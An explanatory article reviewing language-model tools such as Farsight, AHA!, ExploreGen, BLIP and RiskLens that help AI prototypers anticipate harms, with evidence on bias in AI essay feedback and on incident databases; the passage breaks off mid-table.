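# Language-Model Tools That Help Designers Anticipate the Harms of AI Prototypes

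## Why is it hard to foresee the harms of an AI application while prototyping it?

Harm-anticipation tools for AI prototypes suggest whom a planned application might hurt, and how, while its makers are still trying out ideas. The suggestions come from a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. An early example is Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), a plug-in for prompt-writing software. Other tools generate comments on screen layouts inside design programs such as Figma. Listing the people an application could hurt, and how, before its release is called harm envisioning. Designers and researchers did this by hand for years, with mixed results.

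### Prototypes made of prompts

A prototype is a rough early version of a product that its makers build to test an idea. A designer can mock up ordinary software with paper sketches or linked drawings of screens. Machine-learning products were harder to mock up because a working version needed a trained model, which required data, code and an engineer willing to spend time on someone else's early idea.

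Large language models removed most of the work of building an AI prototype. To make a translator, someone can type a few English phrases with their French equivalents, then another English phrase, and the model will usually supply the French. The typed text is called a prompt, and in *PromptMaker*, Jiang, Olson and colleagues (2022) called building prototypes this way prompt-based prototyping. They studied eleven practitioners at Google. Eight, including six designers, took part in a three-week sprint, and three front-end engineers took part in a workshop. The participants could build a working prototype without writing code, finding a custom model or gathering training data. One described sketching an idea in 20 minutes, and by one estimate prototyping was "maybe four times as fast".

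Results from eleven people at one company, using a model from 2021, are weak evidence for any particular speed-up. The broader change is easier to believe. *PromptInfuser* (2023) describes designers and product managers as a new class of people who can prototype AI functions, and *The role of large language models in UI/UX design* (2025), a review of 38 studies, identifies prompt-based prototyping as a dominant pattern in that research.

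Wang and colleagues call people who build this way "AI prototypers". They include designers, writers, lawyers and members of the public, and many have no background in AI or computer science. Jiang's participants were glad they no longer had to bother engineers. But when a designer works without an engineer, the process may lose the only person who has seen a model fail.

### What counts as a harm

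Suppose a teacher with too many essays to mark writes a prompt telling a language model to act as a writing tutor. She pastes in each pupil's essay and passes on the comments. Everyone the application affects is a stakeholder. The teacher is a direct stakeholder because she uses it. Her pupils, their parents and whoever teaches the class next year are indirect stakeholders because it affects them without their using it, and some of them could be harmed more than she could.

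*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) defines harms as "the adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". It sorts the harms found in a review of 172 papers and frameworks into five types, which several later tools use.

Representational harms occur when a system reproduces beliefs that rank some social groups below others, for instance through stereotypes. The essay tutor is a well-documented case. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four older language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, comment on 600 essays by eighth-grade pupils. For each essay, they changed only the sentence in the prompt that described the pupil. When the prompt described the pupil as Black, words such as "powerful" and "excellent" became more common in the comments, and "evidence", "claim" and "unclear"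 became rarer. When it described the pupil as an English language learner, the comments focused more on spelling and grammar and less on the argument. Prompts that identified the pupil only by name produced smaller and less consistent shifts.

Allocative harms occur when a system withholds opportunities or resources from groups that have historically lacked them. An AI writing tool can cause them if its scores decide who enters a course, but not if it only comments on drafts. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) ran a scoring model on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. Among essays that human raters had placed in the same proficiency band, the model gave higher scores to writers with European first languages than to writers with East Asian ones. It is hard to know how much of this gap is bias, because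 the public data record only whether an essay was low, medium or high, and the groups could differ in skill within a band.

Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups than for others. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports larger scoring errors for non-native writers than for native ones when the model had correctly inferred the writer's language background. By contrast, *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) reports little scoring bias by race or age in most of the eight models tested, with gaps of up to 5% on some kinds of essay. Because findings vary, a prototyper can't tell from the literature whether her own tool will have this problem and has to test it.

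Interpersonal harms damage relationships between people, or a person's privacy, health or sense of control. For example, a teacher might paste a pupil's essay about her father's illness into an AI writing tutor that sends it to a company's server, or a pupil might work out that nobody read his essay. Societal harms affect institutions and cultures, and can arise even when no single use of the tool looks wrong. If most schools adopted such a tutor, teachers might lose practice in judging prose and pupils might converge on one approved style of English.

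Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the types overlap, and a single application can cause several at once. Their list is most useful for helping designers imagine harms, although they warn that any list can draw attention away from the harms it leaves out.

### Cheap to change, hard to see

Early warning helps because a prototype is easier to change than a finished product. While the essay tutor is still a paragraph of instructions, the teacher can quickly rewrite it, restrict it to spelling, or abandon it. Once a school has bought it and trained its staff, the teacher would have to persuade other people to accept any of those changes. Wang and colleagues say that during prototyping in general, designers are freer to alter both the design and its aims, and can still consult the people it will affect. But Elsayed-Ali, Berger and colleagues observe in *Responsible & Inclusive Cards* that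 people often consider the societal implications of a technology only after its public release.

An AI application is easiest to change while it is a prototype, when designers also have the least information for predicting its harms. A prompt does not determine how it will be used. A teacher could use the tutor prompt to comment on drafts, a school could use it to set final grades, or a pupil could use it to polish homework before handing it in, and the harms differ in each case. A general-purpose model widens the range of uses further, because small edits to the prompt turn one application into another.

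People prototyping an AI application also tend to imagine users who resemble themselves. Shelby and colleagues trace quality-of-service harms to this habit, because developers tune a system for "particular imagined users" and it then performs worse for everyone else. For example, a teacher who grew up speaking English will probably test an AI tutor that comments on essays with the sort of essay she would have written, and the comments will look fine.

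The feedback may look fine on other essays too. Tan and colleagues found the shifts by generating feedback on the same essays many times and comparing the word counts. A comment like "Your personal story is powerful!" is pleasant, but it doesn't show that a pupil with a different label would have received advice about evidence instead. Jiang and colleagues found that their participants already struggled to judge whether a prompt was getting better at its intended job, so those participants seem unlikely to notice a statistical difference between groups from the same handful of test inputs.

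Many prototypers also don't look for harms. Before designing Farsight, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten prototypers at Google. Six had no expertise in responsible AI (the industry's name for work on preventing the harms of AI systems), and none of those six said they usually considered harms while writing prompts.

### Methods before language models

Microsoft published some of the better-known manual methods. Its Harms Modeling exercise is based on threat modeling, in which security engineers list the ways an attacker could get into a system before anyone tries. A team works through categories of harm such as injury, denial of important services, loss of rights and erosion of social structures. *Types of harm* lists questions and examples for each category. Under educational discrimination, the question is how people might use the technology to determine access to education, and the example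 is an emotion classifier that wrongly reports students of colour as less engaged, which lowers their grades. The team then rates each harm by severity, scale, probability and frequency. At least one outside body, C2PA, has used the method on a real product. C2PA is a coalition that writes a technical standard for tracing the origin of digital media, and it adapted the method to put more weight on human rights.

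Judgment Call, described in *Judgment Call The Game*, is a game for the same purpose. Players choose a product and list its direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders. Each player then draws cards that assign a star rating, a stakeholder and an ethical principle, and writes a product review to fit. For the essay tutor, a player might have to write a one-star review about fairness in the voice of a pupil's mother. The group reads the reviews aloud and discusses them. Several other card decks exist, including an online one that Elsayed-Ali and colleagues built for technology workers.

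Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* acknowledges that the game does not replace research with users, that a whole team may be too unrepresentative to imagine some consequences, and that even with practice, people's imagination is still shaped by their own experience. Microsoft's remedy is a Community Jury, in which people whom the product would affect question its makers and deliberate with them for at least an hour and a half, with a neutral moderator. This is probably the best of the three methods for finding out what pupils and parents fear, but it is far too much effort for a prototype that took 20 minutes to make. Wang and colleagues make the more general point that such toolkits may not fit the way people now develop AI products, where one large model serves many different tasks.

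Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) describe how checklists and toolkits can also limit criticism to the topics they cover and make broader objections seem inappropriate. A team that has rated the tutor's fairness and privacy may feel it has finished before asking the more important question of whether a machine should comment on children's writing at all.

The largest test of harm envisioning began in 2020, when NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required researchers to include a statement of broader impact, good and bad, in every paper. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 statements. The mean length was 169 words, about 10% of papers in effect opted out, and words for benefits outnumbered words for drawbacks. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact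 Statements*, read 300 closely. Some statements listed only benefits, and one declared that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". In 64.3% of the statements, researchers gave some indication of who might feel the effects, though often they named only a field such as healthcare. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) describes ethics statements in AI music research as underused and often ineffective.

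It would be easy to conclude that if AI researchers do this badly, a designer with a prompt has no chance. I doubt the comparison is that simple, because many NeurIPS papers are

 abstract mathematics with no application in view. Ashurst and colleagues found that 25% of theory papers opted out, against 2% of papers on applications. Having a concrete use in mind seems to make the exercise easier to start, and a prototyper has one.

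Timing may matter more than expertise. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded from the wording that most authors wrote their statements near the end of the research, when little could change. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed 446 papers that reviewers at ICLR, another leading conference, had flagged for ethical concerns and that the authors resubmitted elsewhere after rejection or withdrawal. In 217 cases the authors changed nothing related to the concern, in 153 they mainly changed how they wrote about it, and in the remaining 76 (17%) they altered their methods or procedures. The sample omits projects that authors dropped because of a flag, so it may understate the effect of flagging, and product teams face different obstacles, including budgets and managers. Still, most of these authors had already collected their data and run their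 experiments by the time the reviewers objected.

### Two borrowed techniques

The newer tools rely on two techniques that are not specific to ethics. One is heuristic evaluation, a standard way to check an interface without recruiting test users. A reviewer checks the screens against a short written list of design rules and notes each violation. A typical rule requires a program to show what it is doing, so an essay tutor that stays blank for a minute after the teacher presses the button would break it. The method is quick, but it mostly finds faults that the list describes. Designers can now have a language model do the review, and *The role of large language models in UI/UX design* lists heuristic analysis among the uses of prompting.

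The other is the embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two arrows *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by both lengths. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Cosine distance is 1 minus this score. A program can use it to quickly rank thousands of news reports by how close they are in meaning to a prompt, even when they share few words with it. But the closest reports may not describe the most important risks. The prompt for the essay tutor could be matched with a report about pupils who cheat with chatbots,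 which is not the danger that a teacher marking essays most needs to hear about.

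## How does Farsight turn a prompt into warnings?

Farsight compares a prompt with news reports about past AI failures and uses a language model to suggest who might use the planned application and whom it might hurt. It is an in situ tool, meaning that these results appear next to the prompt, in the software where the user is already working. Zijie Wang, Farsight's lead designer, explains why in Georgia Tech's *New Tool Teaches Responsible AI Practices When Using Large Language Models*. He says that people tend to find workshops and online videos about responsible AI tedious, and that most lack the time or incentive to use them.

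### What ten prototypers wanted

Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google prototypers as part of a co-design study, in which future users criticise an unfinished design and suggest changes. Six were software engineers, two were research scientists, one was a technical writer and one was a program manager, so none had the job title of designer. Each brought a recent prompt to an hour-long session, described how they worked, used early mock-ups to look for harms in their own application, and rated design ideas from 1 to 5.

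Three of the four participants with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six did. One engineer admitted using compliance tools such as checklists only when they had to. This engineer would probably have avoided a better checklist too, which is a good argument for showing warnings where people write their prompts.

The participants liked having control over the content. They gave average ratings of 4.2 to adding and editing use cases and to exporting and sharing the harms. AI-generated use cases and a tree diagram each averaged 4.1, and AI-generated harms averaged 3.8. A risk symbol and a list of related incidents each got 3.3, while an animated assistant like Clippy, the talking paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office, got 2.8. A feed of the latest AI incidents, whether or not they related to the prompt, came last at 2.4.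 The gap between the highest and lowest ratings is more reliable than the small differences, which mean little with ten raters. Participants also tried some ideas as working prototypes but saw others only as sketches.

Wang and colleagues combined these reactions with earlier research to set five goals for Farsight. It should help people imagine how others might use their application, because, as one engineer put it, "You don't really know how your tool could be used". It should tie each harm to a use and a person so that users can sort and rank the harms. It should fit into existing work and avoid habituation, where people stop noticing a warning they have seen too often. It should show real examples and let users take an active part. Other developers should be able to attach it to different language models and prompt-writing tools.

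The finished design includes several suggestions from the sessions, such as sorting harms by type, rating their severity and steering what the model generates. It leaves out others, such as game-like rewards, real-time shared editing and automatic rewriting of the prompt to address a harm. Farsight therefore identifies problems without fixing them, although Wang and colleagues later added links to safety resources for users who export their results.

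The finished interface has three parts, and each takes more effort to use than the one before. It opens with the risk symbol and the related incidents, which the participants had rated below most of the other ideas. That order still makes sense because, while someone who has agreed to spend an hour discussing harms may enjoy editing a tree of them, most prototypers at work would have no reason to open one unless something drew their attention.

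### The Alert Symbol

The Alert Symbol appears on top of the prompt-writing tool and updates every time the user runs the prompt. The user can see at a glance whether it is in its neutral, caution or warning state, each more conspicuous than the last.

The symbol depends on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Farsight used Google's PaLM 2 language model to turn more than 3,000 of these reports into embeddings, which are lists of 768 numbers. It does the same with the user's prompt, then compares the prompt's embedding with that of every report.

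Farsight treats a report that scores below 0.69 as irrelevant, one between 0.69 and 0.75 as remotely relevant, and one above 0.75 as moderately relevant. The symbol shows the number of remotely relevant reports in an orange circle and the number of moderately relevant ones in a red circle.

Suppose the database held only five reports, and a teacher ran the prompt for the essay tutor. The reports and scores here are invented:

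| Report | Cosine similarity to the prompt | Label | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils hand in essays written by a chatbot | 0.79 | Moderately relevant | Red |
| A program wrongly accuses a student of using AI | 0.76 | Moderately relevant | Red |
| An exam-marking program gives high marks to nonsense | 0.73 | Remotely relevant | Orange |
| Lawyers submit a brief that cites invented cases | 0.70 | Remotely relevant | Orange |
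| A self-driving car hits a cyclist | 0.58 | Irrelevant | None |

The teacher would see a 2 in red and a 2 in orange. The report about faulty marking bears most directly on her plan, but it adds only to the orange count because the stories about cheating share more subject matter with the prompt.

Wang and colleagues describe the scores as cosine distances, which are small when two texts are alike, but their method of choosing the cut-offs makes sense only if the scores are similarities, which are large when texts are alike. They compared 1,000 random prompts written by Google staff with every incident report and kept each prompt's highest score. They then set the lower cut-off at the 20th percentile of these scores and the upper one at the 70th. If the scores were distances, the highest would belong to the report least related to the prompt, which wouldn't help in judging relevance. In the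 example above, the distances would be 0.21, 0.24, 0.27, 0.30 and 0.42, all below 0.69, so the cyclist would get the same label as the cheating pupils.

This way of choosing cut-offs also determines how often the circles fill. In the sample of 1,000 prompts, about 20% had no report above the lower cut-off, about 50% had at least one remotely relevant report but nothing closer, and about 30% had at least one moderately relevant report. So about 80% of the prompts matched at least one report. Wang and colleagues wanted to disturb people only when a prompt called for more caution. An orange number is only a mild disturbance, but it is hard to believe that 80% of Google's everyday prompts called for more caution.

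The cut-offs compare a prompt with other prompts and do not measure how dangerous it is. If all 1,000 prompts in the sample had been harmless, the same method would still have put a number in the red circle for 30% of them. The cut-offs also depend on the embedding model and the collection of reports. Developers can replace PaLM 2 with another model, but they would need new cut-offs if its scores were spread differently. Adding reports to the database can raise a prompt's highest score but never lower it, so with fixed cut-offs Farsight would give more warnings as the database grew.

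### Why resemblance is a weak sign of risk

Wang and colleagues call the counts a proxy and acknowledge that measuring the societal risk of such applications is still an unsolved problem. They got the idea from plotting 3,474 incident reports and 153 publicly shared prompts on a map by their embeddings, where some prompts landed close to some reports. That shows that prompts and reports can cover the same subjects, but not that the prompts nearest to a report are the most dangerous.

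The method is quick, needs no expert, and leads the user to real events. Several participants in the co-design study had asked for such examples, and one said that real cases involving seemingly innocuous applications would help alert people.

The method's main weakness is that an embedding mostly reflects what a text is about. How much harm an application does depends on other things that a prompt rarely mentions, such as how many people use it, whether anyone checks its output, and what happens to a pupil who gets a bad mark. A safeguard might also increase the count of similar reports. If the teacher tells the tutor to ignore a pupil's race, her prompt may become more similar to reports about racial bias. Richer comparisons seem to help. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) found that GPT-4o preferred incidents chosen partly by features such as technology and field of use to those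 chosen by text similarity alone in 86.2% of 246 comparisons.

When Wang and colleagues tested the finished tool, some users complained about the matches. A prompt for a maths tutor brought up articles about chatbots inventing facts, which two participants found too generic. A prompt for detecting toxic comments often brought up a report about bias in sentiment analysis, the automatic sorting of text into positive and negative. Some participants saw at once that their own classifier could have the same bias, but others missed the connection and passed over the report.

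*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the database as neither complete nor representative. Newspapers favour surprising or controversial cases, only a very small fraction of the incidents they cover reach the database, and almost all of the reports are in English. Farsight also scores each report separately, and the database can hold several reports about the same incident, so one widely covered incident could be counted several times.

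*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains how a harm can fail to enter an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and leave a lasting record. The report then has to reach the database, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer who has money and can attract attention has a good chance of being recorded. Harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may not be, because no single victim can afford to pursue the case and no journalist writes about it. The skewed essay feedback that Tan and colleagues found would probably go undetected, because no pupil or teacher sees enough comments to notice the skew.

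Editors' interests also shape what the database contains. It gained 148 incidents in the three months to July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and worked backwards through the local coverage. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur. With an updated copy of the database, Farsight might find more matches for a prompt that writes campaign videos than it would have in April, even though the application would be no more dangerous.

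A neutral symbol may mislead people more than a red one. Few past incidents resemble a new kind of application, and its maker could take the lack of a warning as a sign that it is safe. A red number at least leads the user to articles, and she can judge for herself whether they matter. The symbol is more useful as a pointer to those articles than as a measurement.

### The Awareness Sidebar

Clicking the symbol opens the Awareness Sidebar. Its upper part, the Incident Panel, lists up to 30 headlines, with the reports most similar to the prompt first. The colour of each thumbnail shows whether Farsight labelled the report remotely or moderately relevant, and clicking a headline opens the original article. Farsight shows related incidents by default and keeps the unpopular feed of the latest incidents in a second tab.

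Farsight uses a language model, not the database, to fill the lower part, the Use Case Panel. It sends the model the user's prompt with a few worked examples of the desired output, a technique called few-shot prompting. The model returns sentences that each describe a group of people using the application for some purpose, with a possible harm underneath. For a writing tutor, one use case was "teachers use it to provide feedback on student writing", and the harm was that pupils might feel their teachers were no longer giving them personal feedback.

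The language model also sorts the use cases into three groups:

- **Intended** uses are those the prototyper has in mind.
- **High-stakes** uses are in fields such as medicine, finance and law, where mistakes cost more.
- **Misuse** covers people who exploit the application to do harm.

Each group has its own tab, and an opening tab shows one example from each. The misuse tab could especially help a teacher who has thought only about teachers. The boundaries between groups are uncertain, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these boundaries vary with the setting and local law. For example, using the tutor to decide who enters a university has high stakes for the applicants, but a model could easily classify it as an intended use because the tutor is meant to mark essays.

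The generated use cases partly make up for the weakness of the incident search, because a language model can suggest a use that has never appeared in the news, including one for a new kind of application. But the generated harms are only suggestions, with no estimate of how likely they are. The sidebar shows them next to incident reports, and the user has to remember that only the reports are evidence that something happened.

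Reading the sidebar can take a minute or much longer. The generated sentences are short, but the headlines link to full articles on other websites, and two participants in the later test remarked on how long the articles took. People ignore an identical warning sooner than a varied one, so users should be slower to ignore the sidebar because its content changes with the prompt.

### The Harm Envisioner

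A button in the sidebar opens the Harm Envisioner, a large window for working through the harms in detail. The language model first writes a short summary of the prompt, which the user corrects before going on. Everything that follows depends on this summary. If it describes the essay tutor as a tool for pupils when the teacher plans to use it herself, the model will list the wrong users and then the wrong harms.

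The summary becomes the root of a tree diagram. Clicking it produces use cases, clicking a use case produces stakeholders, and clicking a stakeholder produces harms. By default, the model generates six use cases (two from each of the sidebar's groups), five stakeholders for each use case (three direct and two indirect), and one harm for each stakeholder. A user who opens every branch therefore sees 6 × 5 = 30 harms, and can ask for more.

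For a prompt that labels text as toxic or harmless, Farsight suggested uses ranging from online moderation to recruitment by hate groups. For the recruitment use, it listed stakeholders including the recruits, the people the groups target and the company that made the classifier. One harm it suggested was that recruits might see material that radicalised them, which few developers would think of while trying to get a classifier to work. Other suggestions were less impressive: moderators, social media users and advertisers might all "feel frustrated or anxious about the accuracy of the AI tool".

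Such a list needs editing, and the Harm Envisioner lets the user rewrite or delete any box. After changing a box, the user can have the model regenerate everything below it, so a correction near the root of the tree has the largest effect. The model assigns each harm to one of the five types that Shelby and colleagues define, from representational to societal. The user can change the type, rate the severity and export the whole tree as a text file.

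She can also add harms that the model missed. Empty boxes with changing hints, such as "increased labor?", appear among the generated ones. Wang and colleagues based this on research about warnings and learning, which suggests that people pay more attention and remember more when they have to contribute something themselves.

Rosa, an imaginary user in the paper's example, is an American who teaches English at an under-resourced school in Vietnam and is building an AI tutor to help with her marking. She notices the Alert Symbol, but the articles in the sidebar are mostly about pupils who cheat. The generated use case about teachers is closer to her situation, so she opens the Harm Envisioner. She rates the loss of personal feedback as very severe and deletes a suggestion that teachers will lose their jobs. Prompted by the hint about labour, she adds that checking the AI's comments might take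 longer than marking the essays herself. She is unsure about a suggestion concerning the school's legal liability and decides to ask her colleagues. She eventually stops work on the tutor.

Rosa is an ideal user because she reads everything, disagrees with the model when she has reason to, and acts on what she learns. Farsight's editing features encourage reflection but don't require it, so a less patient teacher could open every branch and export the result without changing a word. Wang and colleagues recognise that making it easy to envision harms gets more people to start, but that these people may leave the thinking to the model.

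### Farsight Lite

To test whether the editing makes a difference, Wang and colleagues also built Farsight Lite, which has the Alert Symbol and the Awareness Sidebar but not the Harm Envisioner. They compared Farsight and Farsight Lite with a written guide in an experiment with 42 Google employees.

The two versions differ in which people they show the user, as well as in the effort they take. In Farsight Lite, each use case names one direct stakeholder, and the user cannot ask for others. For example, a teacher might read that teachers use the tutor to comment on essays, with one harm listed below. The full version could add indirect stakeholders such as parents. Any difference between the versions in the experiment could therefore come from the extra stakeholders as well as the editing.

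### Use outside the study

Wang and colleagues released Farsight as open-source software in several forms. A browser extension adds it to Google AI Studio, a website for writing and testing prompts. A Python package adds it to computational notebooks, which mix text with runnable code, and has a separate command for each of Farsight's three parts. Developers of other web-based prompt tools can build these parts into their products. There is also a public demonstration, which ran on Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, models that newer ones have since replaced.

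Few people seem to use Farsight. The Chrome Web Store listed 13 users of Wang and colleagues' extension in May 2026 and 7 by late August. The extension was still at version 0.1, last updated on 11 March 2024. In November 2024, their code repository had 18 stars, which work like bookmarks, and two copies made by other developers. Nobody had changed the code since March. According to Ecosyste.ms' *@xiaohk/farsight*, an entry in an index of open-source software, the package for web developers had 35 downloads in one month of early 2026, some of which may have come from automated systems.

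Google promoted Farsight to engineers in May 2024, when the talk *Scaling Responsible AI for Generative Models* (Meier-Hellstern, 2024) presented it as the harm-identification tool among the company's open-source and research projects. The talk doesn't show that product teams used it. The publicly available figures exclude people who tried the demonstration or installed the extension by hand, as well as any use inside Google, where Wang and colleagues had connected Farsight to an internal prompt-writing tool for their experiment. But those figures don't indicate that many prototypers used it routinely.

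## What do other harm-anticipation tools produce, and what do they ask of their users?

Farsight combines news reports about past failures with harms suggested by a language model. Most other harm-anticipation tools rely mainly on one or the other. Suggested harms may never happen. When a tool shows documented harms caused by other products, the user has to work out whether her own product could cause them too.

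### Harms suggested by a language model

AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI) works through the ways an application could fail. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) based it on the ethical matrix, a grid first used to discuss biotechnology in food production. The user describes the application in a few sentences and lists the failures that worry her. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, proposes stakeholders. The grid has a row for each stakeholder and a column for each failure.

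For every cell, AHA! writes the beginning of a short scenario. In one scenario for a hiring application, the reader is an applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified, and the text breaks off at "you may be harmed because". GPT-3 and paid workers recruited online each finish the sentence. In the tests, the error was either a false alarm or a missed case, happened once or repeatedly, was described as severe or had no stated severity, and came with a named type of harm or none. Combining these four pairs of options gave 16 columns.

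Buçinca and colleagues tried AHA! on five imaginary systems, for hiring, lending, diagnosing disease, moderating social media and spotting toxic messages at work. They collected 4,113 answers, of which only 7% made no sense or described no harm. The type of error affected the answers. In the two systems that look for toxic language, missed cases produced more representational harms and false alarms produced more allocative ones. Whether the error was repeated made no clear difference, possibly because the scenarios barely mentioned it. In one, the only change was from "a post" to "posts".

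The workers and GPT-3 named similar numbers of kinds of harm, and their combined answers covered more than either set alone. For the lending system, the workers named an average of 9.0 kinds per stakeholder, GPT-3 named 10.3, and the two together named 13.7. But each cell had three answers from workers and three from GPT-3, so the combined figure rests on twice as many answers. Six answers from GPT-3 alone would probably also have covered more kinds than three. The workers did name more damage to reputations and more representational harms than GPT-3. Using workers also took a lot of effort, because Buçinca and colleagues had to replace about 40% of their responses to each task.

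The user has a long list to read. In interviews, nine people with expertise in responsible AI first thought of harms themselves and then browsed AHA!'s answers, grouped by stakeholder and type. All nine found sensible harms that they doubted they would have thought of. One had forgotten the moderators who have to read toxic posts all day. Another said the hard part would now be "filtering out what are the actionable harms". A long list can be useful in a large company, where one participant imagined using 700 possible legal problems to persuade an executive to pay for more lawyers. A teacher prototyping an essay tutor on her own would have no such use for the list but would still have to read it.

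The nine disagreed about when to use AHA!. Some thought it would give untrained teams a place to start, while others wanted teams to think for themselves first, because a ready-made list is easy to copy into a form. Buçinca and colleagues recommend it mainly as a second check.

Each column in AHA!'s table describes a type of failure, so the table has no cell for harms that arise when an application works as intended, such as pupils' essays converging on one style. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that intended uses and deliberate misuse can also cause harm.

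*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) starts with uses instead, and asked GPT-4 for uses of facial recognition in 46 areas of life. Most of the areas came from the EU's AI Act, a law that sorts AI systems by risk and bans some of them. For each use, GPT-4 had to state the area, the purpose, what the system does, who runs it and whom it affects. One example was a school that takes attendance by matching pupils' faces to a database.

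A second prompt contained the text of the Act and an instruction to answer as an experienced judge. GPT-4 described a system for each use and labelled it prohibited, high risk, or limited or low risk, giving its reasons and any relevant passage from the Act. It produced 138 uses and marked eight as unlikely. It labelled 10 uses prohibited, 66 high risk and 62 limited or low risk. The list covered 72 of the 75 uses that Herdel and colleagues had collected from 97 research papers. It also included 16 uses, such as identifying illegal loggers, that they could not find in a search of three million papers.

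Twelve developers and 13 compliance experts then assessed the results. The majority view among the compliance experts matched GPT-4's risk label for 94.5% of the uses. The experts saw each label and GPT-4's reasoning before giving their own opinion, which weakens this evidence. Herdel and colleagues suspect that some experts just accepted GPT-4's label.

The experts agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nine of the 13 came from a recruitment website and were chosen because their legal jobs probably involved reviewing AI systems. One expert objected to a low-risk label for checking bank customers' identities because the "AI system could see the PIN of the bank card!" A better test would have the experts classify the uses before seeing GPT-4's answers.

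The developers, who did not see the labels, thought most of the uses were only slightly or moderately risky for society, although GPT-4 had labelled more than half of them high risk or prohibited. That gap is a good reason to show developers the labels, but the developers struggled to see how ExploreGen would fit into their work. They usually start with a use and look for a suitable technology, whereas ExploreGen starts with a technology and lists uses for it. Someone prototyping an essay tutor also starts with a use. She could learn from a risk label how the law might treat the tutor, but she would still have to work out whom it might hurt.

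### Harms collected from articles

BLIP is a searchable catalogue of things that have gone wrong with digital technologies, including many that do not use AI. To build it, Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) gathered 42,405 articles about social media, voice assistants and virtual reality from four technology publications. A classifier discarded 37% of them based on their titles. GPT-3.5 read the rest and kept 2,616 that discussed undesirable consequences for society. It summarised each consequence in a short paragraph and assigned it to one of ten areas of life, such as health or politics.

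BLIP's users browse article summaries on cards, search or filter them, save the ones that seem relevant and open the original articles. They do not have to describe a project. BLIP checks for new articles every week, and users can submit others.

Pang and colleagues judged 42 of 50 article summaries to be accurate. One inaccurate summary included a warning that people would talk to their devices more than to each other, which was not in the article, about a translation feature. GPT-3.5 also chose the right area of life only 38% of the time, often because several areas could apply, so someone who filters the cards for health could miss many relevant ones. Because each card is a language model's account of an article, anyone who wants to rely on a documented harm should read the article itself.

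In the first of two studies, nine computer scientists listed undesirable consequences of the technology they worked on. On average, they listed 6.1 from memory, then added 3.9 by searching online and another 7.0 with BLIP. The fixed order makes the comparison hard to interpret. Participants had used up their easiest ideas before they opened BLIP, so finding seven more is impressive. But they were also reading a catalogue of ready-made answers, and they spent more time on it. They found about four new consequences every six minutes with BLIP and about three with search engines, a smaller advantage than the totals suggest.

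Participants also found a wider range of consequences with BLIP, covering an average of 5.0 areas of life, compared with 4.1 from memory and 2.8 from searching. One researcher who studied mental health on social media kept returning to mental health until BLIP showed consequences for privacy, the economy and free speech.

The second study is closer to prototyping because six doctoral students looked for consequences that mattered to their own projects. They saved an average of 7.7 articles in 13 minutes. One student was building a model that learned users' preferences and had not expected this feature to have any consequences. BLIP supplied an article about voice assistants which suggested that too much personalisation could make people less creative. The student had to connect this to the project, and then decided that the team should think more about it. Three students said they would use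 BLIP for future projects, and the other three were neutral.

### Matching a product to past incidents

RiskLens does more to connect past harms to a new product. Tang and colleagues gathered 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new products. A user can choose one of these products or describe her own. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, then classifies the product by eight features, such as its technology, field of use and target users, just as it has already classified every incident.

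A formula uses these features to score each incident:

score = σ(β₁*m*₁ + β₂*m*₂ + … + β₈*m*₈ + β₉*s* + *b*)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for a feature and 0 otherwise. The number *s* is the cosine similarity between the two descriptions, after an adjustment learned in training. Each β is a weight, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the incidents.

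We can apply the formula to two of the invented reports from the earlier Farsight example. The weights below are real, but the matches and text similarities are invented.

| Feature | Weight | Pupils hand in essays written by a chatbot | An exam-marking program gives high marks to nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type | 1.178 | 1.178 | 0 |
| Field of use | 1.058 | 1.058 | 1.058 |
| Scale of operation | 0.940 | 0 | 0 |
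| Deployment setting | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0 |
| Type of output | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0 |
| Target users | 0.650 | 0 | 0.650 |
| Model class | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0 |
| Mode of interaction | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0.489 |
| Text similarity | 0.503 | 0.79 × 0.503 = 0.397 | 0.73 × 0.503 = 0.367 |
| **Total before *b* and σ** | | **5.38** | **2.56** |

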